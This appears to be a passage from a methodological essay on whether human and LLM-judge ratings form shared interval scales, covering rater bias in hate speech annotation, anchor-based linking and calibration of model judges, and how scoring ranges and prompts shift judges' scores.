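Hovland and Sherif suspected that strong opinions caused the bunching. For studies published in 1952 and 1953, they had 300 students, about a third of them Black, sort the same 114 statements, without excluding anyone for bunching. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif adds that the statements that students with strong views pushed away from their own position were mostly neutral. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because in a separate session about two weeks before or after, when students could use as many piles as they liked, those who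 bunched the statements used only three or four.

Moderate sorters might put a hostile statement in pile 1, a neutral one in pile 6 and a favourable one in pile 11, while committed supporters put them in piles 1, 3 and 11. Both groups would agree on the order, but the moderates' two gaps would be equal and the supporters' second gap would be four times their first, so no linear transformation could convert one set of positions into the other. At least one group would have the wrong intervals, and we couldn't tell which from the sortings. No transformation can separate statements that a sorter has put in the same pile, either. Like Hinckley, researchers who drop raters for not fitting a model, as the Berkeley group did with some of theirs, risk removing real differences in perception along with carelessness.

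In *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, LaFave and Sherif repeated the free sorting in the 1960s with 317 students and 25 descriptions of people's views on segregation. Most students used fewer than five piles, but 36% of a mixed group of white students used five or more, compared with 23% of members of a traditionalist southern fraternity and 7% of Black students, whom the researchers considered the most committed. Placements of moderate descriptions varied more than those of extreme ones, though placements at the end of a scale also have less room to vary.

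Changing the type of scale doesn't stop raters' attitudes from affecting their ratings. In *A Psychophysical Investigation of the Influence of Attitude on the Judgement*, people who were more favourable to the church gave higher ratings to favourable statements about it and lower ratings to neutral and unfavourable ones. The general pattern was similar for four types of scale, including magnitude estimation.

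### Differences between groups of raters

In test design, an item shows *differential item functioning* when people from two groups who have the same amount of the attribute have different chances of giving a particular answer. This is a failure of invariance between groups. For ratings of texts, it would mean that two equally hateful comments have different chances of a "yes" for "is this insulting?" because they target different groups. When the chances depend on who is rating, researchers call it differential rater functioning.

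The difference is uniform if it is the same number of logits at every level of the attribute, and non-uniform otherwise. A single shift can remove the difference only if it is uniform and the same for all items, in which case it amounts to a difference in severity.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain why these differences are hard to establish. Suppose two groups answer five items. At equal levels of the attribute, the second group is more likely to say "yes" to item 4 (by 0.6 logits) and item 5 (by 0.8 logits), while items 1 to 3 work identically for both groups. If a researcher wrongly assumes that item 5 is neutral, the second group appears to have 0.8 logits more of the attribute, and items 1 to 3 appear to be biased by 0.8 logits in the other direction. Both descriptions predict the same answers. To choose between them, the researcher needs an anchor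 (an item known to be neutral) or an assumption, such as that most items are neutral. Without either, the researcher can safely make only relative comparisons, such as that items 1 and 5 differ by 0.8 logits in how they work for the two groups, which is true on both descriptions.

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) estimated the severity of each rater in the Berkeley hate speech data twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. The median Black rater's odds of choosing a higher category were 1.42 times as large for comments about Black people as for comments about white people, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59%. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. The two medians differ by 0.38 logits, about a quarter of the distance between the scale's items for insult and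 dehumanisation.

Adding a constant to every rater's result would change which group looks neutral but would not change the 0.38, so the 0.97 does not show that white raters are nearly neutral. Individuals varied widely within both groups, and most showed no statistically significant leaning either way. Krippendorff's alpha did not reveal the difference between the groups, since it was similar among Black raters, among white raters and in the whole pool. Two groups can have equal internal agreement and still give different ratings. *Rating the Raters* applies similar methods to language models.

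A correction based on these results might not work elsewhere. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of the group did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. The result for Black targets is the opposite of the Berkeley result. *ModelCitizens* describes the outsiders as overestimating harm in some cases and underestimating it in others, which treats the group members' ratings as the standard. There are good moral reasons for that choice, but it doesn't follow from the ratings themselves.

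Ratings of generated images offer a more direct test of whether a constant shift can explain differences between raters. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher average ratings than men both for harm to themselves and for harm to others. A constant shift would leave the gap between the two kinds of harm the same for both sexes, but the gap differed significantly. It was also larger for white raters than for non-white raters. A shift can't account for these differences, though a change of unit might account for some of them.

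### Texts with several correct ratings

Even a single careful reader may think more than one rating is right. "Nice work, genius" could be friendly or contemptuous, and a reader who doesn't know the speakers could reasonably defend either "toxic" or "not toxic". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such rating tasks indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Instead of forcing raters to choose one answer, they suggest asking them to mark every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set.

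Forced choices can hide large differences. Suppose 70 of 100 readers call each of two replies toxic.

| What readers consider reasonable | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 70 | 40 |
| Both answers | 0 | 30 |
| Only "not toxic" | 30 | 30 |

The 30 undecided readers of the second reply all chose "toxic". If they had all chosen "not toxic", its score would have been 0.4 instead of 0.7, without anyone's opinion of the reply being different. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when there are more possible response sets than answers, forced choices do not in general determine the response sets, even if raters never make mistakes. With "yes" and "no" there are two answers but three sets (only "yes", only "no", or both). Adding a "maybe" for readers who find both answers reasonable removes the problem.

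Civil Comments is a well-known collection of toxicity ratings. In the version that Guerdan and colleagues used, one option combines "not toxic" with "hard to say". The estimated share of toxic comments and the choice of the best automated judge therefore depend on how many of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", which nobody recorded. Undecided readers might answer differently if asked again, but this is not just random error, because their repeated answers would only measure how they break ties.

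### A distribution or a named population

A mean rating hides disagreement, such as when half the readers rate a political joke 0 and half rate it 4. Reporting how many readers chose each category reveals the split and requires no assumption about the spacing of the categories. Sometimes these counts also show which of two texts has the higher mean, whatever the spacing. If text A has a larger share of ratings than text B at or above each of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then A has the higher mean under any spacing that keeps the categories in order.

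But every distribution of ratings describes a particular group of people. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used 16 annotators, all men from the same country who had training in machine learning, and most were not native speakers of English. "70% of raters" would therefore mean 70% of people like them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists some data sets with much more information about their raters, including one with their religion, politics and experience of toxicity, and an Indonesian one with their disabilities and presidential votes.

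Defining the population of raters more narrowly is more informative but requires more ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares agreement about the safety of generated images within groups and between them, using an index on which 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Generation Z as a whole scored 1.03 and women 1.04, so an average for either group would hide most of the disagreement. Black members of Generation Z scored 1.38. Estimating a share of about 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05 requires 84 raters per group, so ten groups would require 840 ratings of every text. It would be more practical to collect that many only for a small set of reference texts, and use them to check whether the groups rank and space texts alike before pooling the ratings of everything else.

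If the groups differ only in severity, one latent score per text is enough, with a correction for each group. If the groups rank the texts differently, the researcher should report separate scores, or choose one population and explain the choice. For example, a forum worried about losing members should ask its members, while a company testing a children's tutor might ask parents and teachers. Either way, a toxicity score of 0.7 should come with the number of raters, the population they came from, and whether they could answer "both", so that someone else could repeat the survey and check the figure.

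## Whether human raters and model judges share a scale

Few developers can afford 84 readers for every text, so they usually have a language model score the texts and check its scores against a smaller set of human ones. The most common check is a correlation, often a rank correlation, which shows whether the model and the human raters put the texts in roughly the same order. To share a scale, the gaps between their scores must also be in the same proportions. The two sets of scores then differ only by a shift and a change of unit, both of which have to be estimated.

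### Linking through anchor texts

Researchers estimate the shift and the unit from anchor texts, which both the people and the judge score. Suppose people rate three comments 2, 4 and 5 for toxicity, and a judge scores them 30, 70 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two comments determine the conversion, which is to divide the judge's score by 20 and add 0.5. The third comment tests the conversion, which correctly turns 90 into 5. A reply that the judge scores at 50 is then a 3 on the human scale.

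A second judge gives the same comments 30, 70 and 75. The order is still right, and the first two comments give the same conversion, but the third converts to 4.25 instead of 5. No combination of shift and unit converts all three of this judge's scores to the human ones. Two anchors would not have revealed the problem, nor would a hundred if they were all mild.

Real scores contain error, so researchers use many anchors and match the mean and standard deviation:

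linked score = M_h + (S_h / S_j) × (x − M_j)

Here x is the judge's score for a new text, M_h and S_h are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores for the anchors, and M_j and S_j are those of the judge's scores.

### Nine models on the hate speech scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate 5,990 comments on the ten items of the Berkeley hate speech instrument. At least four people had already rated each comment. The researchers then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the language models' answers alone and compared the result with the human scale.

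The human and model scales ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. To compare the spacing of the items, the researchers shifted the human scale until the item about negative sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The items about respect, attack and insult then had similar spacing on both scales, while those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were further apart on the models' scale. Two items also had different positions in the order, because the models labelled comments as hate speech more readily than people did, and as dehumanising the group less readily.

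Linking through one item corrects only the shift, so it is valid only if a logit is the same size for people and models. That is doubtful, because more consistent raters spread the same texts over more logits. But a difference in logit size would have changed the gaps between mild items by the same factor as the gaps between severe ones. The mild items kept their spacing, so logit size can't explain why the spacing of the severe items differs. People's and models' scores for the comments are probably not linearly related either, which a rank correlation can't show.

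The models also used the response options strangely. On a working five-option item, each category threshold is higher than the last, so that "strongly agree" takes more hatefulness than "agree". For the models, the thresholds followed no general order on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and the items about insult and inferiority each had one step out of order. If the thresholds of a three-option item change from −1 and 1 to 1 and −1, the highest share that the middle option can get falls from 58% to 16%, so the item works almost like a yes-or-no question. (People had trouble with some of these options too.)

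Agreement coefficients gave little sign of this. The next table shows ordinal Krippendorff's alpha for four items on 70 comments that had more than 200 human ratings each.

| Item | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Models' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.810 | 0.874 | In order |
| Dehumanisation | 0.553 | 0.723 | Disordered |
| Violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | Disordered |
| Genocide | 0.640 | 0.547 | Disordered |

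The models agreed with one another more than people did on every item except genocide. They can agree well about violence, even if the middle response options mean little, because most comments clearly either call for it or don't.

### Where a single shift fails

Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on the human scale by fixing the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at their human values. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 came closest, at −0.18 logits. GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, which makes its odds of choosing a higher category about 2.1 times those of a rater at zero. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), so a correction for one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

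To test whether one constant per model would be enough, the researchers let each model's severity vary from item to item, and 30 of the 90 model-item combinations differed significantly from the model's overall severity. All nine models were more lenient than expected on "is it hate speech?", meaning they applied the label more readily, and were generally stricter on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only 22% of the models did. People and models agreed that a comment about violence towards disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also considered it a call for mass killing, compared with 11% of the models. The models seem to take the severe items more literally, while applying the label "hate speech" to almost any negative remark near the name of a group.

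The models' severity also depended on the group a comment was about in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their human scores predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally stricter about what counts as hateful, and the less capable ones were more lenient. The human scores serve as the standard, and human severity also varies with the target, so these results can't establish whether the models or the people are biased. Even so, a judge could rank two equally hateful chatbots differently just because they insult different groups.

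For attributes other than hate speech, human raters and model judges may not even put texts in the same order. The hate speech comments ranged from support for a group to calls for genocide, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 fairly small open-weight models. The correlation between the two sets of quality scores was only 0.37. Correcting for the reliabilities they report (0.86 and 0.95) would raise it to 0.41, so random error is not the main reason it is low. The rank correlation between three expert raters and the seven larger models was higher, at 0.69.

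### Workers and judges on the same answers

Developers often want to know what share of a model's answers is good enough to use, which depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) studied this using 45,796 ratings of AI answers to work tasks. American workers with experience in the relevant occupations rated the answers from 1 (needs complete rework) to 9 (superior quality without edits), and 7 or more counted as acceptable. On a test set of 4,501 ratings, they compared the workers with 33 judge configurations that differed in model, prompt and training.

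The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while individual judges found from 3.0% to 97.9% acceptable. In the table, pair accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same task that a judge put in the same order as the workers did, with ties counting as half.

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Mean difference from workers | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
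| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, one answer at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| The same model, all answers together with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |

Claude Opus and the first Qwen judge order answers equally well, but their average scores differ by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. GPT-OSS has almost the right average, but its scores are bunched together, so it passes far too many answers. The best pair accuracy was not very impressive either, since a simple statistical predictor based on the words in each answer and trained on the workers' ratings reached 0.643.

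Lyu and Thompson state in a footnote that they do not claim the nine-point scale has interval properties. Their mean differences are meaningful only if it does. The share of acceptable answers depends only on whether each score reaches 7, so its range, from 3.0% to 97.9%, is the firmer result.

### Why order within a task leaves averages free

A judge can order the answers to every task perfectly and still get every task's average wrong. Lyu and Thompson prove this with a short construction. Let x be a judge's score for an answer to task t, and let x̄_t be the average of the judge's scores for that task. Choose any positive number a_t and any average m_t, and replace each score with:

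x′ = a_t × x + (m_t − a_t × x̄_t)

The order within the task stays the same because a_t is positive, and the new average is m_t. For example, suppose a judge scores three answers to a legal task 4, 5 and 6, and three answers to a nursing task 6, 7 and 8. Adding 3 to the legal scores and subtracting 4 from the nursing scores gives 7, 8 and 9 for law and 2, 3 and 4 for nursing. Every comparison within a task has the same result, but now all the legal answers are acceptable and none of the nursing answers are.

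The construction is linear, so it also preserves relative spacing within each task. A judge's scores could therefore form a perfect interval scale within every task and still give meaningless averages across tasks. The same problem affects reward models, because their zero and unit can differ between prompts.

Limiting scores to between 1 and 9 restricts them more than the proof assumes, but the problem remains. Across 32 configurations, the researchers found more than 7,000 pairs of tasks where a judge ordered the answers to both tasks correctly, yet the tasks' averages moved in opposite directions by at least 0.6 points.

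When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored all the answers to a task together, after seeing examples, it ordered answers better but tracked task averages worse. Its rank correlation with individual workers' ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263, while its correlation with the workers' average for each task fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The researchers found the same pattern with new tasks and workers, using criteria they had set in advance. The joint scores were close to a ranking within each task, so they give little information about whether the task went well overall. The pattern was clear only for this fine-tuned model, so it is not a general argument against scoring answers together.

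The workers' averages are unreliable for individual tasks and occupations. Only one worker rated each answer, and the averages had an estimated reliability of 0.065 for tasks and 0.093 for occupations, although it was 0.731 for broad families of jobs. Under the usual assumptions about random error, even a judge that rated the work in every occupation perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.30 (the square root of 0.093) with the workers' averages. Low correlations with those averages therefore don't prove that a judge is bad. But random error averages out over thousands of ratings, so it can't explain why Claude Opus scored the answers three points lower than the workers did.

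### What each repair can restore

Researchers can convert a model judge's scores to a human scale in several ways. In the table, "average" means the average for texts like the anchors.

| Repair | What it does | Average | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Adds one constant to every score | Restored | Unchanged |
| Linear link | Matches the mean and standard deviation | Restored | Restored if the judge already has the right proportions |
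| Percentile matching | Gives the judge's top tenth the scores of the human top tenth, and so on | Restored | Matches the human ratings if the order is right |
| Isotonic regression | Replaces each score with the average human rating of texts with that score, without reversing any order | Restored | Compressed, more so for weaker judges |
| Model of the human–judge gap | Also corrects for features such as length | Restored if the model is right | Restored if the model is right |

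All five repairs depend on how a particular judge scored the anchors, so a researcher has to redo them for each new judge, though the anchors and their human ratings can stay the same. The repairs also can't correct unequal intervals in the human ratings. If the steps from 1 to 5 are unequal for people, even a perfectly converted judge will have the same unequal steps. Anchors would be more useful if their scores came from a scale that had passed tests for equal intervals, instead of from average ratings.

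### Shifts and linear links

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' averages ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it, although their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli then fitted three corrections using 100 anchor essays and tested them on essays not used in the fitting. The typical error was 191 points without correction, 160 after a shift, 154 after a linear link and 178 after percentile matching. The difference between the shift and the linear link was too small to be conclusive.

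Shifting the scores by a constant corrects most of the mismatch here because the judges differ mainly in severity, but it can't correct severity that changes along the scale. Sunkavalli looked for such changes in four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorting the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the model judges with the other rater. Using the same rater for both would have made the judges look too generous to weak essays and too harsh to strong ones through random error alone. In two sets, the judges were harsher on better essays, relative to the human raters. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth.

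Many individual scores are still wrong after a judge's scores are corrected. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with human raters but failed with one severe judge. Shifting the judge's scores cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then failed with human raters and passed with the judge.

A set of anchors can be small. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, recommend running every new judge on the same 32 recorded conversations and matching the mean and standard deviation. They fitted links on conversations between strangers, then tested them on a different collection, in which callers booked or changed flights. The average distance between the judges' score distributions shrank by 80%.

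Züfle and colleagues say this brings the judges onto a shared scale, but it only matches their score distributions. Two judges can have identical distributions and still rank calls in opposite orders, as when one scores three calls 2, 5 and 8 and the other scores them 8, 5 and 2. On the flight calls, the judges picked the more successful of two calls in 38% to 65% of pairs, while always picking the shorter call was right in 65%. People agreed with one another in 84%. The linked judges therefore gave similar numbers of high and low scores, but often to the wrong calls.

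Percentile matching also can't reorder the texts a judge has scored. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found it the best of 17 methods overall on five collections of five-point ratings, one of which includes helpfulness, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Matching on a five-point scale requires estimating only four cumulative percentages, while the Brazilian essays could have 26 different totals, too many to estimate well from 100 anchors. This difference could explain why their result and Sunkavalli's seem to conflict.

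### Calibrating to the expected rating

Unlike a link, isotonic regression estimates the average rating people would give a text with a particular judge score. Suppose human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A linear link converts a judge score 2 points above the judge's average into a rating 2 points above the human average. The best straight-line prediction of the human rating is only 1 point above the human average, because the correlation is 0.5. This prediction is more accurate for a single text, but predicted ratings are less spread out than actual human ratings.

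In the workplace audit, Lyu and Thompson found that isotonic calibration reduced every judge's average error to 0.003 points or less. However, the best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings, so its calibrated scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.57 points, compared with 1.94 for the workers' ratings. Because of this narrower spread, the number of calibrated scores that reach 7 can differ from the number of workers' ratings that do.

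| Correction | Median error in the acceptable share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.0 |
| Shift | 11.2 |
| Linear calibration | 11.6 |
| Isotonic calibration of the rating | 10.7 |
| Isotonic calibration of the probability of a 7 or more | 0.0 |
| The workers' overall share, ignoring the judge | 0.0 |

The fifth row shows that calibration works best when it targets the quantity the researcher will report. This proves little about the judge, because the constant in the last row does equally well without using any of the judge's scores. Agreement on the overall share is useful evidence only if the judge also gets the shares right for separate groups of answers.

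Compression can also make competing systems look more similar than they are. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of three judges and each type of score, using ratings from an expert panel. The gap between the best and worst diagnostic models fell from 29% to 13%. Some of this may be a correction for harsh judges, but calibrating a judge that predicts the experts' ratings poorly would also narrow the gap. Two judges calibrated this way can have the same average but different units, in which case a 0.1 improvement on one judge's scale is not comparable with a 0.1 improvement on the other's.

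A researcher who needs only a rate, such as the share of replies that are toxic, can correct the judge's figure directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this using the judge's error rates on texts that people have labelled. Suppose a judge flags 80% of toxic replies and 10% of harmless ones. If it flags 31% of a chatbot's replies, and p is the true share that are toxic, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, so p is 30%. The correction still works for a chatbot that is toxic more or less often, provided the two error rates stay the same. It does not show which flagged replies are harmless.

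### Modelling the gap

A judge may give long answers lower scores than people do, whatever their quality. No conversion that looks only at the score can correct this, because a long answer and a short one with the same score need different corrections. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, therefore include such features in their model:

judge's latent score = β × human latent score + γ × features

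Here β sets the unit, and γ is how much each feature moves the judge's score. People and the judge also have separate cutoffs between categories, so the judge can be stricter than people about giving a 5 without being stricter about giving a 2.

Maia Polo and colleagues found that length made a significant difference for all six judges they tested. On a benchmark of answers rated from 1 to 5, the length coefficient ranged from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for GPT-4.1-nano. If people consider two answers equally good but one is a standard deviation longer, GPT-4.1 scores the longer one 0.39 logits lower. This contradicts the common belief that judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute that belief to earlier work that compared whole systems rather than individual answers.

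Correcting for such features can change the order of texts, which none of the simpler repairs can do. The same approach could, in principle, correct the hate speech raters for the group a comment is about. But it works only for features that someone thought to include, and the equation assumes a straight-line relationship between the two latent scores. If a judge compresses the top of the human scale, as the second judge in the anchor example did, the model will get the spacing wrong there. Maia Polo and colleagues consider such errors in the model the main limitation of their method. Estimating the effects of many features also takes more human labels than estimating a shift. With only 20 to 320 labels, they left the features out, and the predictions were still better than the raw judge's.

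### New versions and new attributes

Updating a judge model can undo any of these repairs. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed significantly in all five. It fell by 133 points out of 1,000 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so a school that switched versions between two years would have seen a large drop in scores even if its students' writing had not changed. Linking each version to the same 100 anchor essays removed almost all of this false decline. Having both versions score 20 anchor essays was enough to reliably detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100.

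Calibrating a model judge to human ratings also transfers poorly between attributes and collections of texts. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reports preliminary tests on seven benchmarks with five-point ratings. Calibration from another benchmark was usually better than none, but one method's average error was 0.850 with such a calibration and 0.473 when it was fitted on the same benchmark. A calibration for the fluency of summaries worked almost perfectly for their factual consistency, while calibrations from two collections of chatbot replies made several ratings of summaries worse. A judge calibrated to human ratings of helpfulness therefore needs to be recalibrated before it scores formality.

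## Whether a score survives a change of format or context

Asking the same judge to score the same attribute from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 5 can produce different scores. If both sets of scores form interval scales of the attribute, they should differ only by a linear transformation, though not necessarily multiplication by 20. For example, if a judge never scores above 4 on the short range but uses all of the long one, the multiplier is in effect 25, and a developer could detect this with a few anchor texts. But if three replies score 1, 2 and 3 on the short range and 20, 40 and 90 on the long one, the steps between them are equal on the first range and unequal on the second, so at least one set of scores has the wrong intervals.

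A judge can pass this test even if the gaps between its scores don't match the differences between the texts. If it understates the differences between harsh insults in the same way on every scoring range, its scores will still convert perfectly from one range to another.

### Thirteen ranges of numbers

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers, which it had also written, on thirteen ranges, some familiar (0 to 1, 0 to 100) and some odd (−3.7 to 8.9). The criteria and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. They converted every score to a 0–100 scale, with the lowest allowed number at 0 and the highest at 100, and used the 0–5 range as the standard. Over six benchmarks, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points from that standard, and 5.7% by more than 20.

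With two more benchmarks included, 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and 19.9% did on tasks requiring more judgment, such as writing. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was steadier than most of the checkable ones, at 9.9%. The judge gave almost all of its answers full marks on the 0–5 range, for an average of 97.4 when rescaled to 100, which left few scores to change. The comparison did not include a second run on the same range, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

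The endpoints of the range mattered more than its width. The ranges in this table are all about one point wide, and the table compares scores on them with scores on the 0–100 range.

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Most frequent score | That score after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% | 2.04 | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 16.0% | 7.0 | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% | 4.6 | 90 |
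| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% | 7.0 | 80 |

On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers, apparently because 7 is a more familiar number than 7.2. It also often gave 2.0 on the range that ended at 2.04, but this distorted the scores only slightly because 2.0 converts to 95.

The 81.5% figure doesn't rule out equal intervals. If the judge treated 7.0 as full marks and spaced the other scores in proportion, every converted score would be 0.8 times what it should be, and a linear rescaling would correct them all. Because this harmless change of unit can move as many scores as uneven spacing, a researcher has to plot the scores from one range against those from another to tell the two apart.

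Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. GPT-5-mini also scored answers from eight models on six of the ranges, and the models' ranking was the same on all six. The next table shows the average Arena-Hard scores of five of the eight models on two of these ranges. The last column is calculated from a straight line through the best and worst models.

| Model that wrote the answers | Range 0 to 5 | Range 0.74 to 1.48 | Straight-line prediction |
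|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.6 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 60.6 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.6 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

All eight averages are within 1.2 points of the line, so they come close to passing the interval test, even though 28.8% of the individual scores for GPT-5-mini's answers moved by more than 10 points between these ranges. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 54.1 points to 59.2, so the unit did change, and a 5-point gain on one range is not quite equal to a 5-point gain on the other.

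### Prompt repairs and stronger judges

Kim and colleagues tried two prompts as fixes. One listed every allowed score (6.2, 6.3 and so on), and the other told the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one. The table shows the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 range.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of allowed scores | Maximum and minimum explained |
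|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the ends of the range worked better on every benchmark, but it came close to solving the problem only for mathematics. Most of the mathematics answers were right, so the prompt only had to specify which number means "right". Open-ended replies are rarely perfect, and the prompt didn't explain how to score replies that fall between the ends. Developers can avoid most of this problem by not using such ranges.

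Stronger judges mostly gave steadier scores. On hard science and mathematics questions, switching from the 0–5 range to the range from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points and 12.7% of GPT-5.4's, but 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A large model could still be unsteady. The switch moved 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's scores by more than 10 points, although on the 0–5 range the model was good at giving correct answers higher scores than wrong ones.

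### Ranges that people actually use

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three common scoring ranges, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, using six judges and 5,497 texts. They rescaled the scores and measured how closely each judge's scores agreed across the ranges, using an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. The average was 0.949 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, but 0.740 on MT-Bench, a set of answers to open-ended questions. The lowest value on MT-Bench was 0.479, for Mistral-7B.

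These correlations don't isolate the effect of the range. The judges answered with some randomness, which lowers agreement even when nothing else changes. High agreement is also easier to reach on a mix of toxic and harmless statements than on a set of reasonable answers.

Twelve graduate students rated 150 of the texts on all three ranges. Agreement between the students' average and the judges' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 range, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best choice overall, but the differences are small and the best range varied by collection, with 0–10 best for MT-Bench. The students also agreed with one another slightly less on the 0–10 range, so the lower figure there may not be due to the judges.

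### When zero means neutral

The numbers on a rating scale can have connotations that affect the ratings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate 521 sentences for toxicity and 501 for sentiment, using three prompts and four ranges (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100). They converted the scores to the 1–7 range and compared them with people's average ratings. For each attribute, most of the 120 combinations of model, prompt and range came close to the human average, with a typical gap of 0.16 points for toxicity and 0.07 for sentiment. But changing only the range could shift a model's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points, about a sixth of the scale.

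Most of this instability came from the range from −3 to 3, on which toxicity scores averaged 0.31 points too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute this to judges reading 0 as "neutral". A judge might then give 0 to a harmless sentence that should get −3, and that 0 converts to 4, or "moderately toxic", on the range from 1 to 7. For sentiment, which does run from negative through neutral to positive, the range from −3 to 3 did no worse than 1 to 7. Longer prompts, which described each number, reduced the problem for toxicity. Subtracting a constant from every score might not help, because a judge could overrate harmless sentences while scoring vicious ones correctly.

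The choice of range and prompt also affected which judge agreed best with people. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of range and prompt, but as low as ninth in two others.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also conclude that these judges measure toxicity much better than Perspective, whose scores were 0.82 points too low on average. They calculated this figure after rescaling Perspective's scores linearly to a range of 1 to 7. But those scores are probabilities, so there was little reason to expect a score of 0.5 to match a rating of 4.

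### Using the whole distribution

A judge that writes "7" may have given "8" almost as high a probability. Licht and colleagues used probability-weighted average scores to smooth out the bunching of written numbers. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether these averages also predict people's preferences better than the single most probable score in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). Across four judges and several ways of asking, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

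Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, its most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. In 72% of those pairs, the weighted average favored the answer that people preferred. Giving GPT-4o 99 scores to choose from instead of 9 raised the share of ties to 20%, so the longer scale did not produce finer distinctions.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before it scored made the distribution narrower, which left less information to average. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring answers one at a time, the accuracy of the weighted average was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. (Smaller models did benefit from explaining themselves when they had to choose directly between two answers.)

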